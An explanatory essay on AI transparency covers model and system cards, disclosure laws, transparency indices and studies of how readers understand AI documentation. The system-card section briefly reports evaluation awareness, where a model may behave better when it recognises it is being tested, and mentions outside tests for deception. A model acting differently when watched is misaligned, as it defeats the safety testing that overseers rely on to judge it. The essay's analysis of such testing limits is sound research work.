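# Disclosure without comprehension: what AI transparency requirements let outsiders verify

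## Disclosure, understanding and verification

AI transparency is the practice by which AI developers give outsiders (anyone who does not work for the developer) information about how they built and tested their systems and what those systems do. Much of it is voluntary, as when a developer publishes a report on safety tests alongside a new model, but the law requires some of it. The European Union's AI Act and a California statute known as AB 2013 both require developers to publish a summary of their training data. The EU Act also provides for fuller documents that go to regulators and to companies building on a model. Disclosing information, understanding it and verifying it are separate events that often do not occur together. The usual argument for disclosure duties, that they make developers accountable to outsiders, treats them as a single event.

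A developer discloses information by releasing it. A reader understands the information if they can say correctly what it means for a decision they face. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of eighteen disclosure policies, gives a similar definition. Someone verifies the information by establishing whether it is true without relying on the developer's word.

People can receive information without understanding it. According to Whalen in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, an iTunes customer faces 15,000 words of terms before a 99-cent download. US employers have to post a safety data sheet for each hazardous chemical in a workplace, but Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents.

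Comprehension without verification happens in every supermarket. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Transparency in Food Labeling* (2016) cites a national survey in which more than 60 percent of consumers had consistently used the sugar information on the US Nutrition Facts label. A shopper who picks the cereal with less sugar has understood the label well enough. But the shopper has not measured the sugar and has no means of doing so. (Verification can also occur without comprehension: a clerk can confirm that two computer files are identical without being able to read either.)

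The artifacts that AI developers disclose include documents, source code, training data, evaluation results and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with its code they determine its outputs. A developer may also give an auditor access to the system. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and see outputs, and white-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal computations.

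Outsiders also differ in what they can see and how well they can assess it. A member of the public has only what is on the website. A customer may get a technical manual under contract, and a regulator can demand documents that neither of them will see. Researchers, journalists and professional auditors have skills that most customers lack, but often have no right to anything unpublished. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), which scores developers on their openness, counts only public disclosures, partly because its researchers can verify them. This check confirms that a company made an explicit disclosure, which is what earns the point, but not that the disclosure is true.

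### What would settle a claim

Suppose a company sells banks a system that scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and makes four claims about it on its website. The claim about behaviour is that the system gives men and women with the same finances the same score. The claim about origin is that no private email went into the training data. The claim about process is that an outside firm tested the system before release. The claim about deployment is that the version now scoring applicants is the one the firm tested. Settling these claims would take very different kinds of evidence.

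A tester can check much of the claim about behaviour with only black-box access, by writing pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the scores. One pair with different scores refutes the claim. If the scores match in every pair, the claim still isn't proven, but the tester can estimate a limit on how often it fails. If a share *p* of all possible pairs would get different scores, the chance that *n* random pairs show no difference is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 matching pairs let the tester say, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one pair in 1,000 would get different scores, provided the pairs resemble the applications the bank really receives. The system might also mark down career breaks, which more women than men take, and the paired test would miss this. The company has to state whether such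 a penalty counts as unequal treatment before any test can settle whether the claim is true.

Scoring the system's outputs cannot settle the claim about origin, because such a test can err in both directions. The system could have learned from email without ever showing a trace of it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that generative models in general can memorise a text without ever reproducing it. It also cites work showing that a language model can complete a passage word for word even though the passage was not in its training data.

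Disclosing the dataset helps, but an outsider must still establish that the company trained on this data and on no other. The second is much harder to establish, as Shen and colleagues observe, because a tester has to know what missing item to look for. The best evidence would be the full data and code, along with a repeat of the training that produces the same weights. An inspector could then search the data for email.

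The claim about process concerns what some people did on certain dates. Testing a system doesn't change its weights, so the evidence is in contracts, dated reports and the testimony of the outside firm. If the firm confirms the test in its own name, an outsider relies on the firm's word instead of the developer's, so it matters who paid the firm and who could edit its report. It also matters what "tested" covers, since the sentence on the website would be true whether the firm spent an afternoon with a demonstration or a month with the weights.

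The remaining claim is that the deployed system is the one that was tested. The applicant sees only a decision and, even if the company has published its weights, cannot see which weights the bank's server is running. An outsider with a copy of the tested version can send the same applications to the copy and to the live system. Consistently different scores refute the claim if the system always gives the same score to the same application. Matching scores are good evidence only for the day of the test, because the company may update the system afterwards. To settle the claim, someone with access to the server would have to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the running files (a short string computed from a file, which changes when the file does) with the fingerprint of the tested ones, and keep doing so. The other three claims depend on this one, because even a flawless fairness test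 of one version is of little use to an applicant turned down by another.

### The dispute over mandated disclosure

Legal scholars were arguing about compulsory disclosure well before anyone proposed it for AI. The best-known attack is *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010). The 2011 journal version attributes the failures to the politics that produce disclosure laws, the incentives of the firms that carry them out and, most importantly, the limits on what readers can do with the disclosures. Home loans are a fair test because borrowers have strong reason to pay attention. Shen and colleagues report that there are fifty different federal disclosure forms, too many for borrowers to take in the risks, and conclude that the forms do not curb predatory lending. Summarizing the book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not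 work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) advises policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

"Cannot be fixed" is a very strong claim, and Fung and colleagues have what look like counterexamples. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post the grade from their latest hygiene inspection, from A to C, in their windows. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that kitchens became cleaner, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Fung and colleagues explain this with an "action cycle", in which new information changes what users choose, and the disclosing firm notices the change and improves in response. The cycle starts only if the information is worth having,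 arrives at the time and place of the decision, and is comprehensible. Even then, the policy can fail if users respond in ways that defeat its purpose, as when shoppers switch to biscuits with less sugar and then eat more of them.

Fung and colleagues conclude from their cases that disclosure works best under six conditions. A lack of information must contribute substantially to the problem. People must agree on how to measure improvement, and the facts must be simple enough to communicate. Readers need the will and the means to choose differently, and disclosers need the capacity to do better. Lastly, it must be acceptable for some people to be better protected than others. Congress banned leaded petrol instead of labelling it because it would not accept unequal protection from a substance that damages children's brains.

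The hypothetical loan system does badly on this list. Experts disagree about how to measure fairness, applicants can rarely choose which software a bank uses, and few people would accept women getting equal treatment at only some banks.

Another defence accepts that most people do not read disclosures but denies that this makes disclosure useless. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which disclosure seems to work. One way it could work without a broad readership is for experts to read on everyone else's behalf. The US register of toxic releases, which lists factories' emissions chemical by chemical, is close to unusable for an untrained resident, but regulators and environmental groups can use it. *Transparent to whom* makes a related argument, that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience,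 but such an audience can be small.

Disclosure requirements can also change what firms do, regardless of who reads the result. The European Accounting Association describes recent disclosure rules whose apparent purpose is more to change how firms operate and invest than to inform investors. Trans-fat labeling may be an example. Schleifer read the letters that food manufacturers and oil suppliers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after it proposed a trans-fat label in 1999, and found that they were already working on replacement oils and wanted the label to list trans fats separately. Because this work began before the rule, the rule cannot explain all of it, but a separate line on the label would have given firms something to gain from the replacements.

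This defence seems right but limited, and the evidence for it is mixed. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a review of case studies, finds that disclosure rules often fail to change environmental behaviour and that rules backed by legal mechanisms show the most promise. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book, Bubb thinks the best way to design disclosure is still unknown.

Both versions of the defence also need the disclosed facts to be true, a difficulty that bears directly on AI. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) reports that the register of toxic releases led manufacturers to cut their overall emissions, but that some made only "paper" changes by altering their definitions or methods of estimation. A firm that can improve its figures this way has less reason to change what it does. Expert readers do not solve the problem. The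 accounts of listed companies have some of the most skilled readers of any document, yet Enron's executives hid huge losses from investors until the company collapsed in 2001. The 2004 paper's main condition for success, that information should fit into the routines of users and disclosers, assumes that the information is accurate. That assumption was reasonable in Los Angeles because public inspectors had been in the kitchens.

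People sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) trace the history of this ideal, set out ten limitations to applying it to algorithms, and ask whether opening a "black box" would ever be sufficient. Their doubt applies even to perfectly accurate disclosure, as the loan system illustrates. Someone who holds its weights can see the whole system, perhaps millions of numbers, but cannot tell by reading them whether women get lower scores. They would have to run the system to find out. The weights also don't show what the bank does with a score of 48, which may matter more to the applicant than how the system arrived at it. Weights are still useful to outsiders, who can test them at leisure and learn about the system from the results.

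### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues at Stanford University apply this older literature to laws on AI training data and find three gaps between what the laws promise and what they deliver. One of these, the specification gap, lies between a law's goal and the disclosures that would achieve it. For example, a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their personal data would need a way to query the training set. None of the current policies that Shen and colleagues examined mandates this, and the laws mostly require descriptions instead.

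Lawmakers sometimes want to know how a model behaves but in effect ask for evidence about the data behind it. The EU requires the data behind high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative, partly to reduce discrimination. But Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers make other choices in training that can offset a skew in the data.

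The impact gap is the gap between a disclosure and any change in the world, and it can persist even when the disclosure is adequate and true. Readers may not understand the disclosure, or they may understand it but be unable to act on it. If every model that writes news well has learned from copyrighted articles, a customer who objects has no alternative to buy. Firms may also respond in ways nobody intended. After US law made sesame a declared allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting sesame than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

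The enforcement gap comes between these two. It is the difference between what the law requires and what companies are made to do, and it covers both whether they publish at all and whether what they publish is correct. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with US nutrition labels, a pointed choice because advocates of AI documentation have long held up these labels as their model.

Shen and colleagues report that 48 percent of sampled food products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The figure comes from tests of label accuracy by the FDA, which oversees labelling for about 80 percent of American food. According to GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the FDA tested 300 randomly chosen products in 1994 and another 300 in 1996, and checked whether each nutrient fell within the range that its rules allow.

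| Result of FDA random tests | 1994 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Products outside the allowed range for vitamin A | 48% | 47% |
| Products outside the allowed range for vitamin C | 48% | 12% |
| Products outside the allowed range for iron | 32% | 31% |
| All nutrient values within the allowed range | 87% | 91% |

The labels were mostly right but badly wrong on a few lines, and shoppers couldn't tell which. Regular testing would have tracked changes like the improvement on vitamin C, but by 2008 the FDA had done no random sampling since the 1990s and planned none, citing limited resources and other priorities. It continued to test products it already suspected. Of 1,651 such samples between 2000 and 2006, 24 percent were in violation, but that rate can't be generalized to all food.

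In the ten fiscal years from 1998 to 2007, the FDA's actions over food labelling led to only 21 product seizures and two court injunctions. One injunction was against a bakery with a twenty-year history of breaking FDA rules, and the other was against a maker of dietary supplements that had put drug claims on its labels. The FDA also sent hundreds of warning letters, which its officials consider an important tool, and most firms may have complied. But nobody could know without random tests, and GAO concluded that the FDA had little assurance of compliance. Between 2001 and 2007, the FDA's inspections of domestic food firms fell from 14,721 to 14,566 a year, while the number of firms under its jurisdiction grew by about 14,000 to over 65,000. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) had already found that the number of labels and a shortage of resources hindered enforcement, and that companies had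 much flexibility in how they calculated their figures.

Private lawsuits have done little to fill the gap. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a misleading food label. Competitors can sue, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did when Coca-Cola sold a drink as pomegranate juice. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission was pursuing POM Wonderful over the company's claims that pomegranate juice prevents disease. Consumer groups have sued under state law, but the cost limits how many labels they can challenge.

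Shen and colleagues expect AI data disclosures to be harder to check than food labels. Food agencies employ large numbers of scientists and still cannot check most labels, while the agencies that would have to check data disclosures have few AI experts, if any. A more basic difference is that anyone with a laboratory can buy a tin of soup and measure its vitamin A, but a customer who buys access to a model gets no sample of its training data. Shen and colleagues judge the general statistics that California requires too coarse to verify from the model alone.

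## Model cards and system cards: what developers choose to publish

The model card is the AI document that most resembles a food label. It is a short, structured account in which a developer describes a model's uses, data, test results and limits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a card of one or two pages with every model they release. At the time, people often learned of a model's flaws only after it was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found, for example, that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Her later research with colleagues showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

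The proposed card has nine sections: basic details (such as the version), intended uses, factors that may affect performance, metrics, test data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted it to serve seven groups of readers, including machine-learning practitioners, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. Those affected might use the card to seek a remedy.

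Mitchell and colleagues mainly asked for results broken down by group, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a face detector misses 5 percent of 900 younger people and 25 percent of 100 older people. Its overall miss rate is 7 percent, and a card that gave only that figure would leave out the much higher rate for older people. They also asked for results on combinations of groups, citing a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected her claim because the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black people were men in the factory.

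One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card shows that the model's false discovery rate, the share of its "smiling" verdicts that were wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the model missed a larger share of their real smiles. The original design included a way to verify claims about behaviour, since the test photographs came from a public collection and anyone with a copy of the model could repeat the test.

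The model card proposal was much weaker on claims about origin. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data, for example because the data were proprietary. Their second sample card, for a model that scores the toxicity of comments, lists its training data as proprietary. They also acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards, and also recommended outside audits.

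### From model card to system card

A smile detector has one task, so its developer can list the likely uses and test the model on each relevant group of people. Nobody can write such a list for the model behind a general chatbot. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for standard reports of test results, notes that the guidance for model cards predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests and risk assessments.

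The large laboratories now put this material in a system card, a longer report that comes with a model or product. OpenAI calls its card for the GPT-5.6 models "a detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" their safety risks before deployment. A system card is largely a developer's account of its own safety work, whereas Mitchell and colleagues wrote about the original model cards mainly for people deciding whether a model suits a job.

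Developers do not use the names "model card" and "system card" consistently. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for a classifier of child abuse images and system cards for the company's main models. Google and xAI still publish "model cards" for their leading models. Anthropic replaced "model card" with "system card" on page 13 of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, according to the document's change log.

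The reports differ more in content than in name. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared reports from five leading developers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including attacks by several outside organisations. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed, even on the model's own welfare, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the environmental footprint more. In the blog post *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's card as a 150-page book and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro as a brief overview.

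### The claims in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, is a typical long system card, with a tenth section that starts on page 71. Most of the first 70 pages concern the model's behaviour. In a summary of the card, OpenAI writes that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests, some from real use and some from people trying to provoke harmful answers. A reader with access to both models can write similar requests and compare the answers. But this would test a similar claim rather than OpenAI's own, because repeating OpenAI's comparison requires the same requests and grading rules. The requests from real use are customers' messages, which the company has good reason to keep private.

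The bound on the loan system's failure rate held only if the test cases resembled real applications. On September 9 OpenAI added to the Astra card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh that absence alongside findings on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind reveal little about its behaviour in use.

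The headings of those first nine sections barely reflect the original demand for results by group. Only one covers a particular part of the population, users under 18.

Claims about origin get very little space. The section on data and training begins on page 6, and the next section begins on page 7. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the equivalent section shares a page with the introduction and the start of the safety results. OpenAI writes there that it trained GPT-5.2, like its other models, on public information from the internet, information from third parties, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. This description could hardly be false, because it names no dataset and rules out almost nothing. It doesn't help someone find out whether their email is in the data. Anthropic is no more open on this point. *Behold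 Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists training data and methods among the things Anthropic did not disclose about Claude Fable 5.

Readers can more easily check claims about process, provided the developer names the outsiders involved. The Astra card has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Either could confirm or dispute OpenAI's account. The section on Apollo's alignment tests takes up a page at most, so readers would have to ask how thorough the tests were. Comparing a card with an outside group's own report can expose mistakes. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, a day after publishing it, so that its account of findings by Eleos AI Research matched the latest version of that group's report.

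Claims about deployment are often left implicit, and they are the hardest for a reader to check. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says that results in its system cards come from offline tests unless it notes otherwise. It also treats the results for GPT-5.5 as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which spends more computation on each answer. Anthropic similarly infers that Fable 5 will be about as well aligned as Mythos 5, the version it assessed, because the underlying model is the same. Both inferences are plausible, and the companies deserve credit for stating them, but a customer cannot confirm that two products share a model or that today's version is the one in the card. Versions also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new Astra, appeared on November 17, less than eleven weeks after the first Astra card.

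### What developers fill in

Large laboratories write only a small fraction of all cards. Most are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on the site as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, or 43 percent, had a card, but those repositories accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads.

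Liang and colleagues then used keywords to detect which sections each card contained. For instance, a mention of CO2 counted as a section on environmental impact.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and said much less about how well it worked or where it failed. When they reported test results, they tended to give one figure for the whole test set, a practice Mitchell and colleagues had wanted to end. Developers may also have put little thought into some of the sections they included. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 matched the template of a tool that builds models automatically and also writes part of the card.

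Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment to see whether better cards affect how much people use a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was one of the researchers, wrote a detailed card for each, averaging about 600 words and taking 40 minutes. The team added 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. To allow for changes that affected all models, they subtracted the change in a control group of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone:

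effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Each model's downloads were measured relative to its own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate the result.

In the batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5 percent), while the control group showed no significant change. In the larger batch of 26, downloads rose by 2.2 percent, against 2.4 percent in the control group, so the cards had no visible effect. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the larger batch. This isn't very convincing, because the holiday also fell within the three weeks after the second batch, and comparison with the control group should have corrected for much of its effect. The experiment is weak evidence that cards attract users, because the sample was small and the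 two batches gave different results.

Even a clear increase would not have shown that anyone understood the cards. A download shows only that a person or program fetched the files. The person may have read the limitations carefully, or may just have taken a long card as a sign of a serious developer. A card that readers understood well might even reduce downloads, by warning off people for whom the model was unsuitable. The experiment also did not vary the accuracy of the cards, and a well-written card full of errors might have attracted just as many people. The 29 percent figure does suggest that developers have a commercial reason to write cards, as Mitchell and colleagues had hoped.

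### Newer measurements

Mamirov and colleagues sampled a new set of 100 Hugging Face cards in 2025. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test metrics. About 65 percent mentioned safety tests and about 60 percent mentioned bias, often superficially. These figures are much higher than those of Liang and colleagues, but the sample was small and the scoring method was different, so they cannot establish a trend. Cards are also hard to compare because information on how to use a model appeared under 97 different headings.

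In their main measurement, Mamirov and colleagues automatically scored what developers had published about 50 models. For each item on a checklist, such as "jailbreak" (getting round a model's safeguards), a program searches the web for what the developer has published. Three language models independently label the result as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. The program then adds up the items using fixed weights. Safety tests count for 25 percent of the total, critical risks such as biological weapons for 20 percent, and data for 15 percent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than three dollars. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 percent, and most providers scored below 60. The models lost the most points on tests for deceptive behaviour, 148 out of a possible 200 across all 50 models.

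The best-known measurement is an annual index scored by people. In its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a question about disclosure, such as whether the company gives the size of its training data. The average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They reported many safety and capability tests, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, which affects how reliable the published scores are.

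Part of the fall from 58 to about 41 comes from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the team changed the indicators, made several harder to satisfy, and added companies such as xAI and Midjourney. Some of the decline also reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

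Scores also depend on who writes the report. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports and the Index team compiled the other six from public information. The three highest scorers wrote their own reports, while the team compiled those of the three lowest. Mistral submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its score fell by 37 points. Anthropic did the same and lost only 5, while Meta submitted reports in both years and lost 29, so who writes the report cannot fully explain the scores. Companies that are willing to disclose more may also be more willing to fill in a long form. Wan and colleagues conclude that effort has a considerable influence on scores.

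xAI's 80 percent in one measurement and 14 in the other, both published in December 2025, show how much depends on the checklist. The Index scored Grok 3, whereas Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the card for the newer Grok 4.1, which may explain some of the gap. But their checklist gives 45 percent of the marks to safety tests and critical risks, while the Index has dozens of questions on data, labour, computing and use. A company that publishes safety tests and little else will do far better on the first.

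### What a completeness score leaves out

Both scores measure completeness, or how many of the listed topics a developer has addressed, rather than accuracy. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles. Anthropic then corrected the card to say that it had trained on a mixture of the public training and test sets, though the scores it reported came from other puzzles that the model had not seen. Both versions of the statement were equally complete, and a customer reading the first had no practical way of knowing that it was wrong.

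Some of the Index's indicators are relevant to verification, such as whether a company publishes its weights or the code and prompts for its tests. But they count no more than the others, and the total doesn't show which ones a company satisfied. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for organising published test results, avoids this problem by keeping completeness separate from reproducibility. It covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models and shows systematic gaps in how developers report them.

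Completeness is no better as a measure of comprehension, and may even reduce it. Each added topic can raise the score but also gives the reader more to get through. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports trying to skip the many parts of OpenAI's card that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong" but look exactly as expected. If a reviewer who has read many such cards skips parts of them, a hospital manager will probably skip more. Researchers have to question readers to learn what they understand, as they have done with city buyers, clinicians and analysts.

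### Reasons for publishing less

Developers have several reasons to withhold details. Mamirov and colleagues cite competition, since a detailed report can reveal a company's training methods, data sources or design, and the cost of the staff who would write it. Security is another reason, because a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous biological task might help someone repeat it. Mowshowitz complains that both Google and Anthropic mention informative tests without giving the results, but adds "I get it". A precise list of training sources could also give future claimants evidence for a lawsuit. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion, and that litigation over copyright continues.

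These reasons are serious, but they don't explain everything companies leave out. Security, for example, is little reason to withhold which countries a model's users live in. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their models' weights, which already reveals the models' design, yet they averaged only 30 on the Index. IBM disclosed nearly everything on the list, although a company that sells mainly to businesses may have more to gain from openness than one competing for the public's attention. Wan and colleagues think the differences mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. They suggest that the largest developers want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to reach the top, and that governments may have to step in on some topics.

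Critics also object to who receives the information. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which cannot by itself create public trust. However, private disclosure can help verification, because a company may give a regulator facts that it would never publish, and a regulator with the right powers can demand the evidence behind them.

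## How city buyers, clinicians and analysts read AI documentation

US local governments buy most of their AI from private vendors and often know little about it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of open-records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies lacked basic facts, such as what data a vendor had used to train a system. In 2023 a group of state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, partly to deal with this problem. It wrote a form called the AI FactSheet, with 23 open-ended questions about a system's design, data, tests and intended use. Hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies have used the form.

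Vendors answer voluntarily, but they must now submit a sheet before joining the coalition or selling to its members. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of completed sheets. Its reviewers mainly check that a sheet is complete and leave each government to interpret the answers.

### What vendors wrote

Kuehnert and colleagues collected the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two of the researchers scored each sheet on four topics, using a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 meant partial disclosure and 3 meant substantive disclosure.

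Vendors did best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top score. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest score, ten the middle score and seven the highest. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", without saying what they showed. Answers in the middle group also left out important facts. The vendor of a tool for reviewing building permits said the training data were old project files from municipal permitting departments but did not name the municipalities, so a city could not tell whether those places had building rules like its own.

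Vendors disclosed just as little about how their systems behaved. They reported no performance results on 21 of the sheets, and on 18 of those they mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Others gave a number without describing the test, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A chatbot for residents could answer 90 percent of questions about opening hours correctly and still fail badly on questions about housing aid. No vendor reported results on a public test set, so outsiders could not repeat any of the tests.

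The researchers read the sheets themselves, so these scores do not directly measure city buyers' comprehension. They deliberately used expert reviewers because earlier research had found that procurement staff may lack the knowledge to assess technical claims. But the low scores show that much of the problem lies in the text, since a city buyer cannot find out from a sheet what a model was trained on if a specialist cannot.

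### One form, three purposes

To find out why the sheets were so uneven, Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The interviewees wanted the same form to advertise products, help agencies assess them, and start a working relationship between vendor and buyer.

Vendors often treated the sheet as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, which is reasonable because the registry works as a marketplace. Another, asked on the form about performance, reported that its system cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 percent. A buyer would want to know this, but it doesn't show whether the reports are accurate. Some officials were content with this kind of answer. A finance specialist in a small city cared only about how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

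Other officials wanted evidence that a system was safe and good enough for their purpose. They asked where the training data came from and whether the vendor would keep training its model on the city's data. The sheets rarely gave them enough information to decide, so agencies often relied instead on certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO. These cover an organisation's general practices, not whether its model is biased or suits the job.

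A public form is much better suited to advertising a system than to assessing it. A vendor that lists its system's failures for one buyer also reveals them to its competitors and every other customer. Several vendors worried that public-records laws would expose whatever they wrote to a government, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Some could not have answered fully even in private, because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and did not know what data the original developer had used. A city buying one of these products might not be able to settle claims about where the data came from by questioning its vendor.

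More encouragingly, Kuehnert and colleagues argue that a vague answer can still be useful if it prompts a good question. One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". An official can then ask who the reviewers are, what they look at and how often they overrule the system. Another wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", so the buyer can respond by describing its own. A good working relationship can also help. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that completed the form imperfectly but as best it could, because it "felt safe in the relationship with us".

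This seems right, but the evidence is a few interviewees' accounts and the researchers' own reading of the sheets, with no count of how often officials asked follow-up questions or got better answers. Follow-up questions also help only outsiders who can expect a reply, such as a city with a contract to award. A resident who finds the same sheet in the registry probably can't expect one. Even when the vendor replies, the answer is still the vendor's own claim. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore advise the coalition not to certify products based on the sheets alone, and suggest adding independent audits, pilots and tests.

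The sample probably makes the form look better than it is. The interviewees came from vendors and agencies involved with the coalition, and the researchers recruited some of them through existing contacts. The researchers also volunteered in the coalition and partnered with its leaders. Vendors that avoid voluntary disclosure altogether would probably have written less.

### What readers understood

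*Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) tested comprehension directly with 20 analysts who used machine learning in their work but had no formal training in it. Each analyst thought aloud while exploring a real model card from Hugging Face for a sentiment analysis model, which labelled sentences as positive or negative.

Almost half of the analysts could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it classified text in some general way but could not say what it would output. One mistook the dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure of their answer. These are basic failures, since a reader who does not know what a model is for can hardly use a section on its limitations.

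Readers had trouble partly because the developers had adapted the model from an earlier one, which left the facts spread across two cards. Crisan and colleagues saw no large differences between the ten analysts who wrote code at least weekly and the ten who rarely or never did. Groups of ten are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but programming experience clearly did not solve the problem.

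The researchers then showed the same analysts an interactive card. It opened with a short summary in plainer language, defined its terms, and displayed warnings where a result was based on few examples. Readers could also type in their own sentences and see how the model labelled them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found this version easier to read and understand. But they had all already studied the standard card and had just watched a demonstration of the new one, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the material a second time.

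One analyst liked being able to see whether the model worked without having to take "the word of the developer". This small amount of black-box access lets readers check a document's claims, at least those about behaviour. Typing in a few sentences can expose an obvious fault but cannot establish an error rate. Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) gave 23 designers the documentation of a model that summarises text and asked them to plan a feature for a social media site. The designers found the documentation useful but with significant gaps, and *Designerly Understanding*, the resulting paper, also recommends that readers be able to question the model itself.

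Clinicians have trouble with model documentation too. At a workshop on a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 24 participants from several disciplines understood an average of 65 percent of the documentation. Jargon, unexplained abbreviations, missing context and dense data made it harder to follow. The average doesn't show which parts they missed, and missing the model's error rate would matter much more than missing the name of its algorithm. The figure also comes from only one workshop on one model.

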